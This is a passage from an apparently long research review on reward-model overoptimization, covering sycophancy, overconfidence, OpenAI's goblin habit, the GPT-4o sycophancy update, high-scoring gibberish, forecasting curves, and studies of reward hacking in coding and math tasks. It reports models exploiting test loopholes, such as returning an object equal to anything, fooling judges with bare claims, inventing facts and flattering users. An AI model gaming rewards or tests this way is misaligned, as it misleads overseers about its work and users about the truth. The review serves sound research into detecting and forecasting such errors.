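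Shapira and colleagues ran experiments that help explain such mixed results. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with open reward models. On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, so average sycophancy can fall even when sycophancy rises on about a third of prompts.

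The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the score gap may partly reflect tone. Still, the gap predicted which way behavior would move in a different model that had no such instructions. The researchers also prove that, with unlimited data and labelers whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model favors agreement on average exactly when the labelers' average log-odds favor it. In that idealized case, the error comes from the labelers, and fitting their choices more closely would not remove it.

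In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from five lineages at each available stage of training to find out when sycophancy first appears. All the base models, trained only to predict text, already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the base models the researchers could measure kept their answers, but every later model gave in more often than its base.

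That change can begin before any optimization against preferences. In the Tülu 3 models, giving in was most common after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it kept increasing through preference training. Tülu 3 therefore meets neither the rarity nor the growth condition of the test, and OLMo 2 meets only the growth condition.

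The result also depends on how sycophancy is measured. Later training made the models more confident in their first answers, so a suggestion in the question changed those answers less often, even though it generally shifted the models' probabilities by as much or more. Counting only changed answers would have shown a drop in sycophancy.

### Confident style

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to answers from a standard benchmark. When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence (7 to 10 against 0 to 3), the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the benchmark listed that answer as the worse of a pair. Language models stated mostly high confidence after PPO or DPO, but had used a wider range of scores before.

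The reward models clearly favored confident answers, but these weren't rare to begin with. The study also compares only before and after, so it can't show steady growth.

In a later experiment, the preference for confidence had no visible effect until the researchers added a length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning for 600 steps, and its stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. When they repeated the training with a penalty of 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens, answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change.

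Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimization from length to confidence. Part of the change could also be because a short answer has less room for caveats or for working through a problem. If their explanation is right, whether an error comes out depends on optimization strength and on what other ways of raising the score are available. In this experiment, there was no sign of the problem in 600 steps against the original reward model.

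### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes an error that comes closer to passing the whole test. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI looked into ChatGPT's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

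Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

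This signal applied only when the Nerdy personality was on. But mentions rose at the same time, and by nearly the same proportion, with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had spread to settings where nothing rewarded it directly.

A second cause was that OpenAI had put some of the model's outputs from reinforcement learning into the data for supervised fine-tuning, so models learned the habit by example. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with that personality.

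The audit is good evidence that the reward signal favored these words, although OpenAI ran it after the habit had spread. OpenAI gives only relative increases, so the starting frequency is unknown, but goblins are presumably rare in ordinary answers. Mentions grew during training, but because outputs were reused, it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from optimization. OpenAI published mention rates over training and in public use, but no curve against KL divergence and no measure of quality, so the case doesn't show whether or when further optimization began to lower quality.

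### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, released a year earlier, is not a clear-cut example of latency, because the update that produced it also changed the reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

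The update had done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had doubts about it. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Training for the update had rewarded the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in the trials. The trials therefore shared the proxy's errors, and this affected a release decision.

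OpenAI says that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, but it published no measurement of how strongly these ratings did. Its staff had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the behavior was already known. Most importantly for the test, OpenAI had changed the reward, and nothing in its account suggests that more optimization against the old reward would have had the same effect. The evidence fits a new error, which OpenAI added to the reward and its checks missed, better than an old error that stronger optimization exposed.

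### Meaningless text with high scores

All the errors so far involve text that a person might plausibly write. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search for text that makes no sense but scores highly. Their targets included the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who analyzed reward models that reverse the order of the best outputs.)

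| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 |
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.5 |
| Gibberish from one version of the search | 33.6 |
| Gibberish from another version | 43.8 |

In the more successful version, all 800 samples scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored low, so the reward model overrates only particular kinds of nonsense that hardly anyone would produce by accident.

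These outputs are certainly rare in an initial policy, and the reward model certainly overrates them. They might not become common under normal training, however, because the search that found them ran without a KL penalty. Suppose an initial policy gives each token of a 2,000-token gibberish answer a one-in-ten chance, which is probably generous. A policy that always wrote that answer would have a KL divergence of about 4,600 nats. It would score about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so the switch would increase the penalized reward only if the KL penalty β were below about 0.006. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10^2000 samples to find the answer. An optimizer would therefore have to be unusually unconstrained to reach this error.

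### Could anyone have seen the error beforehand?

A reward model's weights normally stay fixed while a policy trains against it, so the score it would give any output is settled before optimization begins. In that sense, all of a fixed reward model's errors exist before optimization. In practice, they differ in whether anyone already had an output that would have revealed them.

People found reward-model errors involving jargon, vagueness, flattery and confidence. These errors affect ordinary answers, so comparing two answers that differ in the suspected feature is enough to expose them. Confidence scores are a slightly different case because, as Leng and colleagues note, they rarely appear in preference data. The reward models' bias toward confident writing had apparently carried over to a format that was rare in their training data. Still, the researchers could test for this by adding one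 line to an existing answer.

The goblin error probably belongs with these. Scoring the same answer with and without the word "goblin" might have revealed it at any time, but nobody had a reason to try that word. In the GPT-4o case, the error probably came from users' ratings, which existed before OpenAI trained on them. The wrong answers that misled human judges in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiments also stem from an error in people's judgements, since the judges already accepted many wrong answers before training.

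Length is an intermediate case. The reward model's preference for longer answers was measurable from the start and may have been correct for answers of ordinary length, as in the earlier example where quality rises with length up to a point. Any error would be in how it scores answers longer than most of those in its training data. In Singhal and colleagues' conversation data, the reward model's training answers averaged 45 tokens, and the optimized policy's answers averaged 94.

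High-scoring gibberish is the only case here where the error is limited to outputs that nobody had produced when the reward model was trained. The error arose because the human comparisons didn't determine what such text should score, not because people preferred gibberish. A developer who tested random nonsense as a precaution would have seen low scores and been reassured.

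## Can a curve measured early forecast the loss later?

A developer who can't find a hidden error by testing might still hope to predict its effects. If gold reward follows a known formula, a few measurements at low optimization strength would be enough to estimate α and β, and the formula would then give the turning point and the losses beyond it.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curves they had fitted to the earlier results predicted the new ones accurately. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

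However, the prediction was a shorter extrapolation than the number of samples suggests. The formula depends on the distance d, which grew by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, while n grew sixtyfold. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, this range runs from just before the peak to a little past it. The test supports short extrapolations along the curve, but it is little help to a developer who has stopped at n = 10 and wants to predict the result at n = 60,000.

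For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the formula to results at low KL divergence and checked it against results at higher divergence. They had already seen all the data when they chose the formula, so this was not an advance prediction. They had also rejected the version with log(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated badly, so the formula they kept would naturally extrapolate well on the same curves.

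Gao and colleagues never found a satisfactory formula for proxy reward. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) proposes fitting a bell curve to only the highest scores in a sample and using it to estimate the top score in a larger one. In sets of 5,000 scores for a model's attempts at a math problem, the upper tail closely matched a bell curve even though the rest of the distribution was often skewed. A bell-shaped tail would also explain why Gao and colleagues' proxy rewards grew roughly in proportion to d, since the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.30d at n = 10 and 1.35d at n = 100,000. But proxy reward keeps rising whether or not gold reward falls, so even a perfect forecast of proxy reward would not show whether gold reward will fall.

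### Small errors in the coefficients

Suppose the best-of-n formula is exactly right and α is known to be 1, but the estimate of β could be off by 10% in either direction.

| β | Best n | Gold reward at n = 10 | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 6,100 | 0.93 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 0.20 | 1,400 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 0.22 | 475 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.96 |

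The best n varies by a factor of 13, but at n = 10, gold scores in neighboring rows differ by only about 0.03. That is about the standard error of an average over 1,000 prompts, since gold scores have a standard deviation of about 1. Measuring more points on the curve helps less than independent measurements would, because the points come from the same pool of outputs and their errors tend to go in the same direction.

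The peak's location is even less certain in reinforcement learning. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.40, raising β by 10% moves the peak from 20 nats to 13, and lowering it by 10% moves the peak to 35.

These errors don't matter much to a developer who only wants to choose n. If β is really 0.22 and the developer stops at n = 1,400, gold reward is 1.13 instead of 1.14, because the curve is flat near its peak. The forecast is much less useful for predicting the result if someone else optimized harder. At n = 60,000, the same uncertainty about β puts gold reward anywhere from 0.96 to 1.36, which could mean a clear decline from the value at n = 1,000 or hardly any change.

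### A plateau looks the same at first

The formula itself may also be wrong. Before the turning point, measurements show that each increase in optimization brings a smaller gain. That is true of a curve that will soon fall, and equally true of one that will level off. To see how hard they are to tell apart, compare Gao and colleagues' formula, again with α = 1 and β = 0.2, with the curve

R = 1.595 · (1 − exp(−0.706d))

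which rises toward 1.595 and never falls.

| n | Gold reward if it later falls | Gold reward if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.42 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.03 up to n = 100. By n = 60,000, they differ by 0.26, and only one of them shows any harm from optimizing past n = 1,000.

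More data below n = 100 could eventually separate these two curves, but it wouldn't separate every pair of candidates. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, any positive β produces a peak and then a fall, so someone who fits it to data from a curve that is leveling off will still forecast a decline. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula, and a good fit to early data doesn't settle that choice. For example, Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d fitted their win rates about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did.

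Researchers who study how reinforcement learning improves with more compute have the same difficulty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to benchmark scores, one that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and one that bends toward a ceiling. Both fit the data well, but which one predicted better beyond that range depended on the training run and benchmark. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its fitted laws with 10 to 100 times more compute and found them accurate. In the game environment Craftax, however, no single straight line on logarithmic axes described the best achievable results throughout training. Neither study compares a proxy with a gold reward, but both suggest that a law can hold over a long range but not everywhere.

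Early measurements can also be too pessimistic. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold reward fell from the start. In others, it declined or stayed flat at low and medium n, then rose suddenly at high n, a pattern they call "reward grokking". They leave the cause to later work. A developer who extrapolated from the early part of such a curve would have given up on a reward model that improved the outputs at high n.

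Khalaf and colleagues also show how to find the turning point without assuming a formula for the curve. If r(u) is the average gold reward of outputs at position u in the proxy's ranking, best-of-n has an average gold reward of ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

A developer with proxy and gold scores for a pool of outputs can solve this for n numerically. In the earlier length example, the 2.3% of answers longer than ideal would reveal the problem even though gold reward is still rising at n = 10. But a pool of 1,000 outputs gives almost no information about outputs that occur once in 100,000, so any forecast for much larger n still depends on an assumption about them.

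### Forecasting the peak from the amount of data

Another kind of forecast runs from one reward model to another. Gao and colleagues' coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, which let them predict peak gold rewards for different sizes, but they found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. It follows from the bound given earlier, by which M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats allow an average gain in gold reward of at most

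σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is again the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and the responses' gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only the KL budget, K, and gives Mroueh's limit, σ√(2K). It relies on the fact that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the initial policy.

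The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the data brings no gain on average. So the policy can do no better than pick the best response that is both relevant and in the data. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so the smaller one applies.

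Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come reasonably close to the bound. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses about M comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one. For large budgets, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). With enough noisy labels, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well.

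The researchers use these results to propose a practical rule that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller K gives up possible gains, and they warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the rule amounts to increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The rule determines how K should grow, but not its starting value. If p is 0.1 and M is 300,000, the upper bound stops rising at 11.0 nats, while the gain that the construction guarantees stops rising at 4.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, these correspond to about 160,000 samples and about 210. A developer would also have to know p, which is hard to measure. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylized stand-in for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

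The theory doesn't predict a decline either, because its proxy is the expected gold reward given the data and, as shown earlier, optimizing a calibrated proxy harder can't lower expected gold reward. The theory also assumes that unfamiliar responses are as good on average as the ones the initial policy writes. Marklund and colleagues use a similar setup but assume that ordinary behavior is much better than a randomly chosen outcome, and in their model strong optimization ends in catastrophe. Whether gold reward levels off or collapses therefore depends on how bad the unfamiliar outputs are, which can't be learned from measurements on familiar outputs.

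### How well does the data rule fit?

In the experiments described earlier, Aouad and colleagues tested how the height of the peak depends on M. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. Their ten datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The larger datasets used more prompts, so they were also more varied.

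The line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the proxy with 1.7 billion parameters and 97.2% for the one with 4 billion. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the figure for the smallest proxy fell to 95.1%, and a line in log M did slightly better at 95.4%.

Lines in √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart over this range, but they diverge beyond it. If M grew a thousandfold to 300 million, the √(log M) line would predict a further improvement 0.85 times as large as the one measured between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The log M line would predict an improvement 1.11 times as large. In both forecasts more data keeps helping, but slowly, which is probably the safest conclusion to draw from the fits. The reported fits use all ten dataset sizes together, so they are not advance predictions like Gao and colleagues'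 test at n = 60,000.

The theory's assumptions also match the experiment only loosely. In the theory, a policy learns nothing about responses that aren't in the comparisons, so a proxy tested on entirely new prompts should bring no gain. Real reward models do generalize to new prompts, and the theory represents this only through p. The gold scores weren't exactly bell-shaped either. On all four prompts the researchers examined, low scores stretched out further than high ones. The theory fits well despite these differences, which suggests that the slow growth doesn't depend on the theory's details, but also means that the fit is weak support for the theory's explanation.

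For someone worried about hidden errors, the law's biggest limitation is that it forecasts how high gold reward peaks, but not the KL divergence at which it peaks or how far it falls afterward. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policy, since both of their methods select or reweight responses that the initial model had already written. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

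### Sudden drops

All these forecasts assume that gold reward changes smoothly. Gao and colleagues cautioned against relying on their laws to extrapolate, because models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model might break the trends. They also cited Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who had found sudden breaks in simpler settings.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on misspecified rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, true reward dropped sharply at a capability threshold where the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

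An invented example shows how a small increase in ability can cause a large drop in true reward. An agent with ability c can do a task as intended, which earns c points of both proxy and true reward. It can also use an exploit that earns 2c − 3 points of proxy reward and no true reward. The agent picks whichever earns more proxy reward, so it does the task when c is below 3 and uses the exploit when c is above 3. As c goes from 2.9 to 3.1, proxy reward rises from 2.9 to 3.2, and true reward falls from 2.9 to 0.

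Below the threshold, true reward lies on a straight line, so fitting a curve to data from that range can't predict the drop, however much data there is. Proxy reward doesn't indicate the drop beforehand either, and at the threshold it only starts rising faster. Predicting the switch would require knowing that the exploit exists and how quickly the gain from using it grows with ability.

Averages can hide such switches. If each of a thousand tasks has its own threshold, average true reward may decline smoothly even though the reward on every task drops suddenly. Gao and colleagues' curves average over many prompts, and their results for one prompt, the riddle about the sponge, jumped up and down. Their smooth curves also track a single policy as it is optimized further. They compared only two policy sizes, so they had little chance of finding a capability threshold like the ones Pan and colleagues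 found.

### Later tests of breaks

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a threshold in language models. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete set but less than 10% of the complete set. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion.

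These numbers fit a steady trend just as well as they fit the "threshold-like" pattern that Beigi and colleagues describe. The share of hacks rose by about 18 percentage points per doubling from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (about 2.2 doublings), and by 17 points in the next doubling, from 7 to 14 billion. Showing a threshold would require testing more sizes between 1.5 and 7 billion.

Hacking doesn't always increase with model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it became less common as models grew to 32 billion parameters, though it never disappeared. With the better of two reward designs and clean data, the largest model hacked 11.9% of the time. With a reward based only on outcomes, training still pushed a model of that size in the wrong direction on average. A trend in capability measured under one reward may therefore not hold under another,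 and may even reverse.

Breaks also happen within a single training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions. It earned separate points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and being correct. Reward and accuracy rose together early on. Later, with reward at about 0.50, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to collect the easier points without finding the right answer.

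*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that went from hacking to honest problem-solving and then back to hacking. Its experiments suggest that the return to hacking depends on how much reward honest work earns. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which got fewer right, still went back to hacking. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count toward each training update, and both models went back to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. This resembles the example with two strategies, since the models switched when the honest one no longer earned enough reward. A developer watching the honest phase would see a good trend, but how long it lasted would depend on how hard the later problems were.

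Beigi and colleagues found an early signal outside the reward curves. At different points in training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. The share of programs for which the 14-billion-parameter model answered all three questions clearly and specifically passed 35% near step 124. Sustained hacking, meaning that at least a quarter of new programs were hacks in two evaluations in a row, began near step 164. The signal also added information beyond the current hacking rate. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of programs were hacks, those with a high share of clear answers reached a hacking rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low share.

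That is a better forecast of hacking than the hacking rate itself, but it came too late to predict when gold reward would start to fall. Gold reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100, about 24 steps before the signal passed 35%, and eventually fell to 0.12. Some of the early decline came from programs that passed the incomplete tests but only part of the complete set, and these programs didn't count as hacks. The researchers also chose the 35% mark after seeing the results, and they could write their questions around hacked programs because they had built the loopholes themselves.

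## Can anyone forecast which errors will appear?

A curve of gold reward gives one number for each optimization strength, so two reward models with different errors can produce the same curve. For best-of-n sampling, the curve depends only on r(u), the average gold reward of outputs at position u in the reward model's ranking. One reward model might overrate invented sources and another might overrate flattery. If the two kinds of bad answer are equally common, equally bad and equally overrated, r(u) is the same for both models, so gold reward is the same at every n.

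Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a real case that comes close. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed reward hacking.) They trained two reward models, one from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model, and matched them at 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons. They then optimized two small policies against each with reinforcement learning. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models. After 600 steps, they asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions on studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

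| Policy | Reward model | Share of proxy gain that gold reward didn't match | Invented details, before and after | Factual questions left unanswered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 83% → 97% | 10% → 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 83% → 17% | 10% → 67% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 95% → 100% | 21% → 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 95% → 30% | 21% → 98% |

The Qwen policy ended with almost the same unmatched share under both reward models, but it learned to make things up under one and to avoid the question under the other, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. Earlier, at 4 nats, the unmatched share was 14% with the Qwen reward model and −14% with the Llama one, where gold reward had risen more than proxy reward. Neither the earlier shares nor the final ones indicate what the policy was doing.

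### Best-of-n as a preview

Forecasting the kind of error requires looking at outputs. Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer could draw many outputs from the initial policy and read the ones the reward model scores highest. The developer wouldn't need a list of suspected errors. Some theory supports this method, because outputs selected this way, called best-of-n outputs, are distributed almost like those of the policy that reinforcement learning is meant to produce at the same KL divergence from the initial policy.

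However, the preview covers only the early part of training. Matching a run that ends at 50 nats would take about e^51 samples per prompt, or 14 billion trillion. Wang and colleagues drew 256 samples per prompt, which gives at most 4.5 nats, but their reinforcement learning runs ended between 112 and 261 nats.

In their results, the best-of-n preview missed an error involving formatting. They measured how much a habit contributed to the gap between proxy and gold reward by removing it from the outputs and scoring them again. When they trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap by step 600, but it accounted for none in best-of-n samples. At step 100 of reinforcement learning its contribution was −20%, so even a forecast based on the first sixth of the run would have had the wrong sign.

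Best-of-n also gave a poor forecast at equal KL divergence. At 4 nats, the unmatched share for the Qwen policy and Llama reward model was 28% under best-of-n and −14% under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n did correctly suggest that the Llama policy would have a larger unmatched share than the Qwen policy, whichever reward model was used. Wang and colleagues attribute that difference to the Llama policy's weaker starting point, which left less real quality to gain.

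A preview can work when the error is already common among ordinary outputs, as with the lists and bold text that became more frequent as n grew.

### Do a reward model's preferences predict what the policy learns?

Another approach is to measure how much extra reward a reward model gives outputs with a certain feature, then predict that the policy will produce more of that feature. Wang and colleagues call this extra reward a "price" and conclude that policies follow it. Their data partly support this for the direction of change, but not for its size.

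On outputs from the two initial policies, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. Both policies trained against it later invented details almost every time. Neither reward model scored answers that repeated a user's wrong suggestion much differently from answers that didn't (−0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations), although the gold reward scored them much lower. After training, the policies' tendency to follow such suggestions had changed by at most 9 percentage points.

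The Llama reward model fits less well. On the Qwen policy's initial outputs, it scored invented details and honest uncertainty equally, which would suggest no change, but invented details fell from 83% to 17%. For the Llama policy, the paper's appendix implies an initial preference of 0.56 in favor of invented details, but they fell from 95% to 30%. That preference is uncertain because the policy initially invented details 95% of the time, which left at most about 15 honest answers for comparison.

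The policies may have found a kind of answer that was rare when the researchers measured the preference. After the Qwen policy was trained, the Llama reward model scored its invented details 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations below its honest answers. The policy's answers had changed while the reward model stayed the same. A preference measured on the initial policy's outputs compares only the kinds of answers that policy gives before training.

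The size of an effect also depends on the policy. With the same Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. Wang and colleagues don't offer a formula for predicting the size of an effect from a preference, and four combinations of policy and reward model would be too few to fit one. Still, this is some of the most relevant evidence for overoptimization, because the rewards were learned from comparisons. The researchers chose invented details and sycophancy in advance, so for those two errors the study tests forecasts of known errors.

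### How common was the error to begin with?

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the policy writes, so an error's initial frequency should affect how soon it spreads. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simple test of this. Researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They ran a separate experiment for each word and recorded when half of the stories contained it.

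| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

For words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the initial frequency shortened the spread by three to five steps. Extending that rule to "Tuesday", which was rarer, would predict 28 to 34 steps, but the word was in only 47.7% of stories and still spreading when the run ended at step 100. The rule therefore fails for rare words, which are the ones a developer would most need to forecast.

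The initial frequencies are also rough. All six match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once. Its true frequency could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.16%.

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for training to find, but the experiment shows this only for a word used about once in several hundred stories. A 100-step run with 128 stories per step produces 12,800 stories, so a word used once in a million stories would have only about a 1% chance of appearing, unless training made it more common for some other reason.

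Rewarding "Tuesday" also had side effects that would have been hard to guess. The model switched to a different kind of story, the share of stories with the word "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and eight other tracked words moved by more than 5 points. Similarly, in OpenAI's case, raccoons and pigeons appeared along with the goblins. By contrast, rewarding "copper", which fits naturally into a forest story, changed almost nothing else. A forecast can therefore name the rewarded feature correctly and still miss much of the change in the outputs.

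The rest of the task also affects how soon an error takes over. In another set of runs, the model had to satisfy formatting rules while also receiving a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the model had to pass every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when the model could gradually improve on seven rules. All of these rewards were programmed, and the researchers knew the error because they had planted it.

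### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the timing of reward hacking on a much larger scale, with 325 training runs on coding problems. The tests had known loopholes, and a program labeled each output as correct, a hack or neither. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks.

In these experiments, the initial hacking rate didn't determine the onset. A policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one that hacked less often. From the same initial policy, the onset also shifted with the order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings. These results are compatible with Prime Intellect's table, which compares different words under one model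 and one set of training conditions.

Their simulator, SimHack, tracks three probabilities for each problem, one per label, instead of the network's weights. At each simulated step, it samples outputs from these probabilities, assigns them rewards, and updates the probabilities for all the problems. A successful hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on another. The researchers fitted these cross-problem effects to 10 real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups, without using any training runs of the larger model.

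| Basis for the forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The onset of hacking is random enough that using five real runs to predict the median onset of five others was less accurate than using the simulator. One of the eight setups lowers the average error of both methods, because both had an error of exactly zero on it. The most likely reason is that hacking never reached 50%, in which case the researchers' rule records the last step as the onset. Without that setup, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

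Deng and colleagues needed real runs in which hacking had already occurred and a program that could recognize it. The simulator can therefore forecast when a known error will take over under a programmed reward, but it can't represent an error that the labels don't cover.

Such a forecast may not carry over between model families either, since both models in the SimHack test were Qwen models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was hard to get Qwen models to learn hacks through reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25% and Qwen used fewer than 5%, so the models' similar ability to hack did little to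 predict how often they would do it.

### Which flaw will a policy find first?

An error can spread only if the policy produces it and the reward model rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two and came closest to forecasting the kind of error. Their rewards came from language models that judged whether an answer to a math problem matched a reference answer. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single symbol or a bare claim to be correct. For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated

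exposure = 256 × (share of the policy's answers with the pattern) × (share of problems on which the judge accepts it)

The exposure is the number of worthless answers of that type, out of the 256 in each training step, that the judge would reward at the start of training.

In one run, a pattern made up 2.5% of the policy's answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, for an exposure of 4.3. Another made up 0.7% and the judge accepted it 86% of the time, for an exposure of 1.5. The more common pattern spread first, though someone who examined only the judge would have named the other as the bigger danger.

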